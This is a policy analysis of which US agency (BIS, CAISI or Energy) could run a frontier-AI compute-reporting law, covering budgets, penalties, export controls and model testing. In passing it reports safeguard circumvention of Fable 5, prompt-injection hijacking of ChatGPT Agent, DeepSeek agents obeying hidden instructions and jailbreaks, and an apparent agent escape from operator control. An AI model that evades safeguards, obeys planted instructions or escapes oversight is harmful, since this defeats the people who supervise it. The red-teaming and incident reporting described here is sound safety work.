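BIS already does much of the work that a compute-reporting law would require. It collects mandatory declarations from chemical plants and nuclear suppliers, fines large technology companies, and wrote the 2024 reporting proposal. The doubts are about its lack of machine-learning staff and the way presidents and cabinet secretaries use its powers in bargaining.

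### Staff and money

Congress gave BIS $235 million for fiscal 2026 (Torres, 2026, *BIS Budget Request (FY2027)*). GAO found that BIS's funded positions rose from 403 in 2013 to 585 in 2024. Much of the recent money went to controls on Russia and to a new office that screens foreign technology in American supply chains. GAO also found that BIS has no long-term workforce plan and works out its staffing needs one budget at a time. That is a poor way to prepare for a reporting program whose number of filers could grow quickly.

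The enforcement unit has $122 million and 299 positions, not all of them agents. Under Secretary Jeffrey Kessler, who runs BIS, gave these figures to the House Foreign Affairs Committee in July (Kessler (2026), in *FY27 BIS Budget*). He said the unit had more leads than it could handle and only 25 officials stationed abroad, and he asked for 669 enforcement positions. The request for the whole bureau is $450 million and 1,077 positions, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS Looks to Significantly Expand Enforcement in FY 2027*. A year earlier, BIS asked for $303 million (*BIS FY2026 Congressional Budget Submission*, 2025) and got about three-quarters of that.

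The new request includes 38 specialized engineers, up from 19 in the previous year's request. Their job is to judge whether a product falls under export controls and to testify in criminal cases. They could easily calculate a cluster's maximum speed from its parts list, but they are less likely to notice when a company understates how much of that speed it uses. S&P Global (2026) reported that when a member of Congress asked whether BIS had done its own analysis of two Anthropic models, Kessler said that assessing models was CAISI's job.

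BIS does better on handling secrets, at least in theory. Its officials use intelligence reports when they review license applications, so it has cleared staff and access to classified networks. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 also shields license applications from public-records requests. But the inspector general's testers got into BIS's systems unnoticed, and AI companies' filings would be a more attractive target than most of what BIS holds now.

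### The reports it already collects

BIS runs three compulsory reporting programs, two of them under arms-control agreements.

| Program | Who files, and when | Who checks | Penalty for not filing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | Plants that make, process or use certain chemicals above set amounts; yearly | International inspectors, with BIS escorts | Up to $5,000 under the 1998 law, since raised for inflation; up to a year in prison if deliberate |
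| Additional Protocol on nuclear safeguards | Companies in certain civilian nuclear work, such as uranium mining or making centrifuge parts; yearly, with quarterly reports on some exports | The International Atomic Energy Agency, with BIS escorts | Up to $25,000 under the 2006 law, since raised for inflation; up to five years in prison if deliberate |
| Industrial surveys under the Defense Production Act | Any company BIS selects; by the date in the survey | BIS | Up to $10,000, a year in prison, or both, if deliberate |

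The chemical program is the closest model for AI. By the end of February, a plant reports to BIS what it made, processed or used in the previous year. Each autumn, it forecasts the next year's activity. If its plans change, it must file an extra declaration at least 15 days before starting the new activity. The 2024 AI proposal had no such requirement, so BIS might have learned of a new training run only after it had finished. The chemical program's rule would have given BIS at least 15 days' notice before the run began.

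The government then sends the national declaration to the treaty organization in The Hague, which chooses plants to inspect. BIS alerts the plant and sends a team to accompany the inspectors, partly to protect trade secrets. If the owner refuses entry, the government can get a warrant. If a plant fails to file, BIS can ask the Secretary of State to issue a notice of violation, which the company can contest before an administrative law judge.

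BIS has long experience collecting confidential forms from hundreds of industrial sites and bringing outsiders into a factory without revealing its secrets. It has less experience checking the forms itself, because foreign inspectors do that. An AI reporting program would have no such inspectors unless Congress created them.

The industrial surveys give BIS more freedom to choose its questions, but the answers depend on what companies know. When BIS surveyed companies about older types of computer chips in 2024, about half could not tell where their chips came from. AI developers should know more about their training runs, since they plan them in detail and pay for every hour of computing.

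### Fines and prosecutions

The 2018 act gives BIS strong powers for an office of its size. It can demand records, inspect premises and issue subpoenas, and its agents carry guns and make arrests. It can fine a company about $375,000 or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater, and bar it from exporting. Willful violations can bring up to 20 years in prison. But these powers apply to exports, and a company that trains a model in Texas and keeps the weights there has exported nothing, so Congress would have to extend them to domestic training. If Congress used the same formula for fines and treated the cost of a training run as the value of the transaction, the developer in the earlier example could owe nearly $1.4 billion, compared with $10,000 under the Defense Production Act.

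BIS has used its powers against large American companies. In April 2023 Seagate agreed to pay $300 million for selling more than seven million hard drives to the Chinese company Huawei. Huawei was on BIS's Entity List of foreign organizations that generally can't receive American technology without a license. In July 2025 Cadence, which makes software for designing chips, agreed to a $95 million penalty for sales to a Chinese military university. Kessler also cited settlements of $252 million with Applied Materials and $36 million with Bosch.

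He told the committee that total penalties had risen from $16 million in 2024 to $324 million in 2025, and credited the Trump administration. The increase looks more impressive because 2024 was an unusually quiet year. In 2023, Seagate alone had agreed to pay almost as much as BIS collected in penalties from everyone in 2025.

These cases are also slow. Cadence's illegal sales ended in 2021, four years before the penalty. An AI developer could train and replace several generations of models in that time, so a reporting program would need small, quick fines for late or incomplete notices as well as large ones for lying.

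Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told a House subcommittee in April that new enforcement agents would pay for themselves through fines (Roll Call, *Lutnick urges boost for trade enforcement at BIS*, 2026). A reporting program would do badly by that standard, because perhaps 15 companies would file at first and, if the program worked, most of them would never be fined. A bureau that defends its budget this way would be tempted to keep its best people on smuggling cases.

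### What BIS knows about chips

BIS learns from export license applications which chips a company wants to ship, how many, to whom and for what use. This information would help it check reports about clusters abroad, but not about the 100,000 chips in the example if the company installed them in Texas, because delivering chips there doesn't require an export license. Most of the largest American clusters are in the United States, so BIS's main source of information leaves out most of what a reporting law would cover.

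The November 2026 rule on remote access gives BIS more visibility into data centers abroad. Chinese companies had been renting advanced chips in other countries' data centers instead of importing them. The rule requires a license to supply chips to any data center that the seller knows will provide "significant" computing to companies based in China or other countries under US arms embargoes, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Data centers that already served such customers have until mid-February 2027 to get a license.

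"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance. BIS calculates this figure by multiplying a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the number of bits in each operation. The chips in the example perform 1,000 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so each counts for 16,000 units and about 750 of them reach the limit. A cluster that size has less than 1 percent of the speed that would have triggered a report under the 2024 proposal. BIS is therefore preparing to track much smaller groups of chips than a reporting law would require, though only abroad and only for certain customers.

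Two of the rule's provisions would be useful for compute reporting. The first adds together data centers that share work over a network, so an operator cannot avoid the rule by dividing its chips between buildings. The second requires licenses for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand but exempts shipments to qualifying American-owned users, provided the seller reports them. BIS could compare those reports with what American developers say about their clusters in the five countries.

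A shipping record doesn't show how chips are used after they arrive, or whether they stay. But BIS's investigators have experience tracing shell companies and hidden owners, which is the skill needed to catch a developer that splits one training run between two subsidiaries. If Congress also made chip sellers report large domestic sales, BIS would be well placed to match sales with clusters and find the owners who had not filed. Without those reports, it would know little more about an American data center than CAISI does.

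### Who decides what BIS does

BIS announced in its press release *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) that the rule was "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. Other departments often comment on export rules, but regulators very rarely announce that somebody else wrote their rules. Congress was then questioning Commerce's leaders about Nvidia, which may explain why the White House gave the work to others.

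The same rule removed most of the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system for chips and some model weights that BIS had issued in January 2025. BIS had said in May 2025 that it would not enforce the Diffusion Rule, but the rule stayed in the regulations for another 18 months, and companies had to plan around it.

The affiliates rule was in force for even less time, six weeks. In September 2025 BIS extended the Entity List's restrictions to any company at least half owned by listed organizations, which closed a well-known loophole. China objected strongly and soon tightened its own controls on rare earths, metals that manufacturers need for magnets and electronics. After President Trump met President Xi Jinping at the end of October, the United States agreed to suspend the rule for a year from November 10 as part of a trade truce. Whether it returned in November 2026 then depended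 on trade talks, although the loophole was equally dangerous whatever their outcome.

BIS also stopped adding names to the list after October 2025. By July 2026 this was its longest pause since 2008, S&P Global reported, citing the Center for Strategic and International Studies. The truce is a likely cause, though nobody in government appears to have confirmed it.

Several of BIS's most experienced career officials left in 2025, and that August Reuters reported that thousands of license applications had stalled. One official called it the longest backlog in more than 30 years. Reporting deadlines for AI developers would be of little use if their reports then sat in a similar backlog.

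### The controls on Mythos and Fable

Anthropic released Fable 5, a version of its Mythos model with safeguards against hacking, on June 9, 2026. Researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, found a way around some of those safeguards. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned this on a June 11 call with White House officials, who referred him to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. The next evening Lutnick wrote to Anthropic that it needed a license before giving any foreign national access to Fable 5 or Mythos 5. The company could not check its users' nationality, so it shut off both models for everyone.

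Anthropic objected in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that it had received only verbal evidence, and that other public models could find the same software flaws. It added that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but through a fair and transparent process set out in law. Kessler told the House committee that the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's evaluation of the risk. Herrera and Nolan cite a Washington Post report that the NSA had been pressing for emergency controls before Fable came out, which offers some support for the idea that officials had wider concerns.

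Lutnick signed the letter, but he seems to have been one of several people behind the decision. Transformer describes it as the outcome of a struggle for influence involving Bessent, White House Chief of Staff Susie Wiles, the former AI adviser David Sacks and several business leaders. CAISI seems to have tested Fable a few days before the shutdown, with little effect on the outcome. Kessler said the letter did not need review by the State, Defense and Energy Departments, which normally help decide on license applications. Bessent and Wiles later pressed Commerce to restore access. On June 26 Lutnick let a list of trusted organizations use Mythos 5 (Reddie, 2026, *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*), and on June 30 Commerce lifted the restrictions (Miller, 2026, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*).

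The legal basis was weak. Commerce used an "is informed" letter, which privately tells one company that it now needs a license. BIS had often sent such letters to chip companies about particular Chinese customers, but Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* calls the breadth of this one unprecedented. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains the main difficulty. Giving a foreigner controlled technology inside the United States can count as an export, but only if the company releases the technology itself. Fable users get answers without seeing the model's weights or code. Commerce could argue that a rival can copy a model's abilities by collecting enough answers. But export rules do not treat handing over a finished program as releasing the technology itself, even though an expert can sometimes reconstruct the source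 code from it.

BIS would have had a somewhat better basis if it had kept the Diffusion Rule's category for model weights, but even that might not have covered people who only use a model over the internet.

At the July hearing, Kessler said that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they did not cooperate voluntarily. That threat might well persuade developers to file reports on time, but it could also make the reports less candid. A developer that reported a worrying red-team result would be sending it to the office that could restrict the model by secret letter the next day, without warning.

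### Nvidia and Megaspeed

Megaspeed, a Singapore computing company, has bought more than $4.8 billion of Nvidia's advanced AI chips since June 2024, according to a letter members of Congress sent to the administration on November 11 (Senate Banking Committee, 2026). At an assumed $40,000 each, that would be about 120,000 chips, more than the example company needs for its training run. In 2024, Commerce's investigators began examining whether Megaspeed was diverting chips to China.

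What happened next is disputed. The New York Times, citing unnamed officials, reported that Nvidia's general counsel contacted the investigators in August 2025 and said he had Kessler's permission. The case later moved to the Justice Department, apparently at that department's request, according to Public Trust Tracker's *Commerce Department's Megaspeed export-control inquiry and its transfer to the Justice Department* (2026). Commerce says it acted "strictly by the book". Prosecutors have filed no public charges.

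The affair became a scandal in the autumn of 2026, when Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, acknowledged a close personal relationship with a Megaspeed executive whom news reports described as a suspected Chinese intelligence operative. Three Republican committee chairmen asked Huang, Nvidia's general counsel and Kessler to appear (Select Committee on the CCP's *Chairmen Moolenaar, Mast, and Crawford Send Second Request to Jensen Huang* (2026)). A fourth requested briefings from Nvidia and Commerce (House Committee on Energy and Commerce's *Chairman Guthrie Requests Briefings from Nvidia and Department of Commerce Over Megaspeed*). On November 19, House Democrats opened their own inquiry into Nvidia's influence over the case (AsiaOne's *Democrats open probe into Nvidia influence on US Megaspeed investigation* (2026)).

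The allegation may be wrong, and a company's lawyer can properly call investigators. Moving a case to prosecutors can be a sign that it is serious. But even if nobody acted improperly, BIS spent more than a year on a suspected diversion while the company at the center of it bought enough chips for a frontier training run. If the reporting is right, a supplier with access to the under secretary got closer to an investigation than it should have. AI developers have similar access to the administration.

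### How much would a statute fix?

The best argument for BIS is speed. It has a draft rule, lawyers who know the Defense Production Act, agents who can get a warrant, and forms it could adapt from the chemical program. It could probably collect the first notices within months of a law passing, while a new agency would still be setting up.

BIS's lack of machine-learning expertise is a real problem, but ten good engineers could read everything the roughly 15 companies would file. BIS could hire them if Congress allowed higher salaries, or borrow them from CAISI. Borrowing would work only if BIS had to take their advice, because CAISI's tests had little influence in June.

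Political pressure is the more serious objection, though the trade truce may be the wrong example of it. China wanted the affiliates rule suspended because the rule hurt Chinese companies. It would gain very little if American developers stopped reporting to Washington, so a president would have little reason to offer that in a negotiation. The chemical declarations have continued through several trade disputes, and there is no sign that anyone has tried to bargain with them. Congress and a treaty require them, whereas BIS can suspend the affiliates rule by amending its own regulations.

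The danger is closer to what happened to Anthropic and what the New York Times alleges about Nvidia. Kessler serves at the president's pleasure and reports to Lutnick, so an official could send hard questions to a disliked developer or accept vague answers from a favored one. A statute could fix the filing dates and the core questions, but it could not make officials scrutinize every company equally.

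Congress could at least limit what BIS can do with a company's report. The 2018 act exempts most export-control decisions from the usual public comment and court review, which suits urgent decisions about foreign buyers. If BIS could use the same exemption to restrict an American model because of what its developer reported, developers would have good reason to report as little as possible. A rule requiring written reasons and a prompt hearing before a judge, like the one in the FRONTIER Act, would let the government act on an alarming report while making it less risky for developers to be candid.

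## Could the Center for AI Standards and Innovation run it?

CAISI employs the kind of engineers BIS would have to borrow, and they already test models from the leading developers. But it has only about 30 people and no power to demand anything from a company. In 2026 the White House also removed the director chosen to lead CAISI, had the center delete an announcement and stopped it from publishing assessments.

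### From safety institute to "super intelligence"

The Commerce Department set up the AI Safety Institute within NIST in November 2023, a few days after President Biden signed his order on AI. The institute wrote safety guidelines and tested models for dangerous abilities. In June 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick turned it into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. A week earlier, he had said that people wanted a place to find out whether a model was safe, but "we're not going to regulate it", according to ETCentric's *Safety Institute Is Now Center for AI Standards and Innovation*.

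On September 29, 2026, President Trump ordered the government to replace the term "artificial intelligence" (White House, *Fact Sheet*, 2026). CAISI then became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI, though the older abbreviation is still more familiar.

Its mission stayed almost the same. According to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, the center makes voluntary agreements with developers, tests models for cyber, biological and chemical risks, and studies foreign models. It also has to guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by other governments. In March, its chief of staff listed focus areas beginning with spreading the use of AI through the US economy (NIST (2026)). The center therefore has a small dual mandate, separate from Commerce's larger one. Salvador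 and colleagues would expand it by having the center provide technical support to the AI export program. A reporting statute would do better to remove the promotional tasks.

### People, money and legal basis

CAISI has about $15 million for 2026, according to Transformer. Congress provided $10 million, and the rest is half of a two-year, $10 million loan from a federal fund for modernizing technology. Its British counterpart, the AI Security Institute, has nearly six times as much money and more than three times the staff. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) puts the American budget at one-eighth of the British one but leaves out the loan. Both comparisons imply a British budget of $80 million to $90 million.

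At the two dollars per chip-hour assumed earlier, $15 million would pay for about three days of the example company's 145-day training run, so CAISI could not check a filing by repeating much of the training. Reading the filings would be far cheaper. Ten engineers at the top ordinary federal salary would cost about $2 million a year, but that many would be equal to a third of the center's current staff.

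No statute created CAISI, so a future Commerce secretary could close it as easily as Lutnick renamed it. Its tasks come from Lutnick and from the White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025. Salvador and colleagues list 15 tasks from the plan alone, or about one for every two employees. These include evaluating Chinese models for propaganda, helping to write security standards for data centers and organizing a hackathon.

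The same paper proposes something close to a reporting program. Congress would direct CAISI to collect confidential reports from developers on where AI is heading and to write a quarterly report for senior officials, with a classified annex. Developers could choose not to report, so the plan has the same gap as the rest of the voluntary system. Still, the proposal is notable because it comes from a think tank allied with President Trump.

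### What its testing agreements allow

The institute signed its first agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2024. In May 2026, CAISI added Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, and Commerce said it had renegotiated the two older agreements to match the administration's priorities. The agreements let the government evaluate models before and after release and do joint research with the companies, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*.

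This access gives CAISI information that a filing could not supply, because its staff can question the model directly and discuss odd results with the engineers who built it. However, the agreements cover models but not computing clusters. Even a developer also has little to test until training is well under way, and by then a reporting law would already have required a notice.

### How good are its tests?

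The best public example of CAISI's skill is from 2025, when its testers found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that operates a computer for its user. Other defenses seemed at first to make both flaws harmless, but the testers combined the flaws with a technique for hijacking the agent and gained control in about half of their attempts. OpenAI said in September 2025 that it had fixed the flaws within one business day. An agency that checks companies' red-team results needs people who can find flaws the companies' own testers missed.

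That month CAISI also published a comparison of three models from the Chinese company DeepSeek with four American ones, on 19 benchmarks. In one test, CAISI gave AI agents ordinary tasks and hid malicious instructions in the material they had to read. Agents running DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times more likely to follow the hidden instructions than agents running the American models. In another test, CAISI made openly harmful requests using a common jailbreak. The same DeepSeek model complied with 94 percent of them, compared with 8 percent for the American models.

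These tests are clear, and the differences are large. But a finding that Chinese models are less safe also suits American companies and the department that promotes their exports. CAISI would have shown its independence better by publishing an equally unflattering report on an American model.

In October 2026 CAISI's partner Scale AI released DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions whose answers could serve harmless or dangerous purposes. Experts chose the questions, and evaluators with doctorates reviewed them. Scale ran about 30 frontier models on the test, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026). The models answered about half of the questions correctly, and the best reached roughly 67 percent. Models usually answered even when they recognized that a question could have a dangerous use.

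A result like that would help CAISI judge a company's claim that its model declines dangerous chemistry requests, but it does not measure how much the answers would help a novice in a real laboratory. DualChem is also better evidence that CAISI can find a good contractor than that it can do the engineering itself. Scale announced the partnership in February 2025 and took 20 months to deliver the first benchmark, during which several generations of models came out.

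CAISI compares less favorably with its British counterpart. According to Transformer, OpenAI's documentation for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for Mythos and Fable list several vulnerabilities that the British institute found and none from CAISI. The White House had told CAISI to stop communicating with the public for part of that period, which may explain some of the difference. The companies may also have kept some of CAISI's findings private. But CAISI has probably found less, since it has a third of the British institute's staff.

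CAISI also depends heavily on a few people. In July, Transformer described Paul Christiano, who once led model alignment work at OpenAI, as CAISI's head of AI safety and cited him as an example of its strong technical staff. A month later, Gold described him as a former adviser to the center.

### Access to classified work

CAISI's mission statement limits it to leading "unclassified evaluations", so it has to work with other agencies on classified work. In November 2024 the institute set up and chaired an interagency task force called TRAINS (Testing Risks of AI for National Security). Its members included the Defense Department and the NSA, the Energy Department and ten of its laboratories, Homeland Security and CISA, and the National Institutes of Health. Each agency was to contribute its own experts and secret information, and the institute was to supply the knowledge of AI.

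This arrangement makes sense for testing a model's knowledge of nuclear weapons, because the people who can judge the answers already work at the Energy Department. It is less suitable for receiving reports, because if officials classified part of a company's filing, CAISI would need enough cleared staff and secure rooms to keep working on it. Some CAISI employees are national security specialists, but the center has not published how many of its staff hold clearances, and OpenAI's proposal to give it classified computing suggests that it lacks enough of that computing now.

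The task force also works only if its members can meet. In 2026 the White House barred CAISI from interagency meetings for a time, Gold reported. After the June executive order gave the classified benchmarks to other agencies, Senator Ted Budd, a North Carolina Republican, asked the White House in a letter to let CAISI and the NSA work together (Office of Senator Budd, 2026). The two have since done so at least once, when they wrote guidance on AI incidents with CISA in October.

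The center would also have to store filings securely. NIST writes security standards for other agencies, but that does not prove its own systems are secure. In 2013 it had to take its public database of software flaws offline after finding malware on two of its servers.

### What the White House did in 2026

In April the White House removed Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, four days after he started as the center's director. Transformer attributes the removal partly to the administration's hostility toward Anthropic. Burns's replacement, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months (Axios, *Scoop*, 2026). NIST's director, Arvind Raman, took over temporarily (Bennet, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*, 2026) and was still doing both jobs in November.

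The White House had CAISI delete its May announcement of the three new agreements. Gold's sources told her that the White House said the announcement would conflict with an executive order Trump planned to sign. A White House can reasonably ask an agency to delay news that conflicts with a coming policy. It is harder to see why the center should also have stayed away from meetings with other agencies, since its attendance might have helped them prepare the order.

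In June the administration told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments of models. Budd objected that companies used CAISI's findings on Chinese models to avoid unsafe products. CAISI had little say in the June controls on Mythos and Fable, and Fall held technical meetings with Anthropic only after officials had acted. According to Transformer, CAISI also had only a marginal role when the White House delayed and then approved OpenAI's GPT-5.6.

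The record since then is more mixed. ABC News reported in November that CAISI had stopped publishing its research, but after news of the halt, NIST's site listed an assessment of GLM-5.2, a Chinese model released on June 16. The halt seems to have had an exception for at least this model. In November the center also asked for comments, due by February 22, 2027, on draft guidance for measuring "uplift", the extra help a model gives someone beyond what they already know (NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026)).

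The October guidance, *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (NIST, NSA and CISA, 2026), is the most useful for a reporting program. It defines a control incident as one in which an AI agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that get around its operator's limits or oversight. It defines near-misses separately, and one of its ten practices is notifying the government. OpenAI's July escape would probably qualify as a control incident. An agent tricked by an outsider's hidden instructions would not, because the guidance counts those as instructions. The three agencies deferred a common severity scale, so the guidance is not ready for use in a law with fines. But CAISI has begun defining what companies would have to report.

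In the most worrying recent change, which has not been announced, the White House asked CAISI officials to report informally to one of its offices, according to two former officials whom ABC News quoted anonymously. Critics fear that the White House could soften or suppress findings that embarrass the industry. Others argue that being closer to the president could bring the center more attention and money. Both could be true of a testing office, but interference is a greater risk at an office that reads confidential filings, because outsiders could not detect it.

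### Does NIST's tradition rule it out?

The main objection to CAISI is that it belongs to NIST, a laboratory that does not regulate. Congress founded NIST in 1901 as the National Bureau of Standards and has mostly left enforcement to others. NIST publishes the technical requirements for gasoline pumps and grocery scales, but state and local inspectors test the devices and penalize the sellers. Companies show NIST their problems partly because it will not fine them. On this view, if CAISI could punish developers, those who now lend it unreleased models would send lawyers instead of engineers.

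The June shutdown of Fable, only days after CAISI's evaluation, was a partial test of this. Other developers could have concluded that showing a model to CAISI was dangerous, whether or not the evaluation influenced the shutdown. Yet Transformer reported in July that CAISI was testing frontier models as before. A month or two is a short time, and companies had other reasons to stay on good terms with the administration. But cooperation with CAISI evidently does not collapse as soon as the government takes tough action.

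If CAISI gained the power to fine companies, it would probably still get the filings a statute can require, such as how many operations a training run will use. But it could lose some of the conversations in which engineers volunteer that a result looked strange. A statute cannot easily compel those conversations, and they are CAISI's main advantage over BIS.

NIST already makes some decisions that hurt companies. It and a Canadian agency certify encryption products after private laboratories test them. Federal agencies generally cannot use an uncertified product to protect sensitive data, so a maker that is refused a certificate loses sales. In 2023 a NIST office also wrote binding rules for chipmakers that take federal subsidies. They must notify the government before a significant expansion in China, and they may have to repay the whole subsidy if they break the rules. In both cases the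 company wants a certificate or money from the government, and a reporting law would offer AI developers neither.

### NIST's power to investigate buildings

One NIST program has the legal power to compel evidence and offers companies nothing in return. After the World Trade Center collapsed in 2001, engineers studying the collapse had trouble getting the building plans, and much of the steel went to recyclers before they could examine it. Congress responded with the National Construction Safety Team Act of 2002. When a building failure kills many people or could have, NIST's director can send a team to enter the site, inspect records and take evidence. The director can also subpoena documents and witnesses.

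Congress put limits on the power that let NIST demand facts without becoming the body that assigns blame. NIST cannot make anyone adopt a building standard, and nobody can use its report as evidence in a lawsuit for damages. In some circumstances, NIST must also keep safety information confidential if releasing it would discourage people from volunteering more.

NIST has used the act sparingly. By 2021 it had opened five investigations, into the World Trade Center, a Rhode Island nightclub fire that killed 100 people, the 2011 tornado in Joplin, Missouri, Hurricane Maria in Puerto Rico, and an apartment tower collapse in Surfside, Florida. It has mostly obtained evidence by asking for it. When New York City withheld recordings of emergency calls and interviews with firefighters, NIST negotiated an agreement to review them. Relatives of victims complained that NIST was too reluctant to use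 subpoenas, and there seems to be no public record of it going to court to enforce one.

The results were still often good. NIST's three-year study of the twin towers made 30 recommendations, and several led to changes in the model codes that cities use for tall buildings. The building industry kept working with NIST on standards throughout. That cooperation is fair evidence that a laboratory can hold subpoena power without losing an industry's trust.

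NIST's building investigations are weaker evidence that CAISI could run a reporting program. A building owner usually meets NIST's investigators once, after a disaster, but a developer would deal with CAISI every quarter. The act has no equivalent of a late filing, so NIST has had no practice issuing routine penalties. The investigations are also slow. More than four years after the Surfside collapse of June 2021, NIST had not published its final report.

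If the example company claimed the implausible 8 percent utilization, CAISI's engineers would be more likely than BIS's to notice. But today they could not make the company show them its logs. A power modeled on the 2002 act would let them get the logs, and the Justice Department could ask a court to fine the company if the figure was false. CAISI's testers would then collect facts but not decide the punishment. Developers might still see little difference, since the evidence for a fine would come from the people testing their models.

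### A statute, more money or a move

Writing CAISI into law, as the AI Security and Innovation Act would do, has support from both parties. Salvador and colleagues argue that this would protect the center from political turnover. They mainly fear that a future administration would assign the center work on diversity, while many Democrats fear what the current one is doing. The bill would stop a Commerce secretary from closing the center unilaterally.

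A statute that only established the center and listed its duties would have prevented very little of what happened in 2026. The White House could still have removed Burns and held back the assessments. Congress would need to write more specific provisions.

| Event in 2026 | Provision that could prevent a repeat |
| --- | --- |
| Removal of the director after four days | A fixed term, with dismissal only for stated causes |
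| Deletion of the May announcement | A duty to publish a list of testing agreements |
| Halt to publishing assessments | A duty to publish results within a set time, with a classified annex where necessary |
| Exclusion from interagency meetings | A seat for the center on any body that oversees frontier models |
| Little influence over Mythos and Fable | A duty to get the center's written opinion before restricting a model |

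Officials could still ignore CAISI's advice under the last provision, but its opinion would be on record, and they would have to explain why they ignored it if the company went to court or a committee asked.

Giving CAISI more money is the least disputed remedy, though it may be the hardest to achieve. President Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told Representative Obernolte in January that CAISI could "certainly benefit from more resources", FedScoop reported. Salvador and colleagues suggest $50 million to $100 million a year, but a House procedural rule limited the June bill to $20 million, according to Transformer.

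The larger budget would matter most for testing, which uses a lot of expensive computing. A reporting program for about 15 companies could fit within $20 million, provided Congress did not expect the same 30 people to run it in addition to their current work. Extra money would also help the center recover when a senior engineer leaves, but it would not give the center a permanent director or make the White House take its results into account.

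Moving CAISI out of NIST would address the objection about regulation most directly. The Great American AI Act would have moved CAISI elsewhere in Commerce and had it license private auditors. The AI Security and Innovation Act only calls for a study of moving CAISI to another Commerce office or making it a separate agency within the department. The FRONTIER Act would do something similar by giving the work to a new under secretary. A separate office could hire lawyers and investigators without changing the character of NIST, which also calibrates instruments and studies fires.

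Leaving NIST would make the center more vulnerable to politicians. NIST's scientific reputation has protected the agency from them before. In 1953 its researchers found that AD-X2, a popular battery additive, did not work. Commerce Secretary Sinclair Weeks, who thought the manufacturer deserved a fairer hearing, forced out the director, Allen Astin. Hundreds of agency scientists threatened to resign, Weeks reinstated Astin within months, and a National Academy of Sciences committee confirmed that the tests had been sound. Nothing similar happened after Burns's removal. The center's staff of thirty is easier to ignore than a national laboratory, and outside NIST it would have even fewer colleagues to defend it.

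The pressure on CAISI in 2026 also came from officials above NIST, so moving the center elsewhere in Commerce would leave it exposed to the same people. According to Gold, some officials have suggested moving it into the White House, where it would be fully exposed. If Congress wants to keep the engineers but limit political control over them, the director's term and the duty to publish matter more than which part of Commerce they work in.

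## Could the Department of Energy run it?

The Department of Energy has the supercomputers, classified networks and scientists with security clearances that CAISI lacks, and a bipartisan Senate bill would have it test frontier models. But most of the companies it polices are its own contractors, and it has signed partnerships with the leading AI developers.

### The Hawley-Blumenthal bill

Senators Josh Hawley (R-Missouri) and Richard Blumenthal (D-Connecticut) introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* in September 2025. It would give the Energy Secretary 90 days to set up an evaluation program. The program would run classified tests to estimate how likely a model is to escape control, deceive its operators or become a weapon for a foreign adversary. Every developer of a model above the threshold would have to take part.

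| | BIS proposal, 2024 | Hawley-Blumenthal bill |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Trigger | Training run over 10^26 operations, or a large cluster | Model trained with over 10^26 operations |
| When the developer reports | Every quarter | When the Secretary asks |
| What it hands over | Answers to written questions | Detailed information on training; possibly the code, training data and weights too |
| Who can change the threshold | BIS, by rule | The Secretary, but only if Congress passes a resolution approving the change |
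| Penalty | Up to $10,000, a year in prison, or both | At least $1 million a day |
| Effect on release | None | No release until the developer complies |
| End date | None | Seven years after enactment, unless Congress renews the program |

The department could collect far more information than BIS planned to, but it might learn of a training run later, because the bill has no equivalent of the April 15 notice in the earlier example. The bill covers anyone "taking steps to initiate a training run", so the Secretary could probably demand information before the run began, but would first have to find out about it some other way.

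The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants governments to prevent the premature development of superintelligence, supports the bill. MIRI's *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act* (2025) praises it for requiring disclosure before deployment but criticizes it for requiring none before training or internal use. The praise is a little generous, since the developer has to provide documents only on request. The criticism is right, because the bill defines deployment as giving someone outside the company access, so a developer could use a new model for its own research for months without triggering the ban.

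Companies that only own computing clusters would have no obligations. But the Secretary would have to send Congress a plan for permanent oversight within 360 days, including proposals for "automated and continuous monitoring of AI hardware usage". Reporting on clusters could therefore come later, if Congress acted on the plan.

Chemical Facility Security News' *Review* (2025) argues that the bill gives the department no formal power to regulate but creates "a de facto regulatory scheme", because it combines demands for information with a penalty. That seems fair. The Secretary could not block a model for failing a test, but the developer must supply whatever is "necessary to carry out the program" before releasing it. Because the bill sets no deadline for the Secretary's requests, an official who disliked a model could delay its release by asking for more information.

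The penalty also has a minimum but no maximum, which is unusual. A violation lasting 145 days would carry a fine of at least $145 million, which is the maximum under the FRONTIER Act. A developer one day late with a minor document would owe at least $1 million. Officials may hesitate to impose such a large fine for small violations, which are the most common kind in any reporting program. The bill doesn't specify who would impose the fine or how a company could contest it.

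The bill also has no rules for protecting what developers hand over, and the Trade Secrets Act may not cover the laboratories' contractors. It provides no new money either (Chemical Facility Security News, *New Cosponsor Added for S 2938*, 2026).

### The push for a vote

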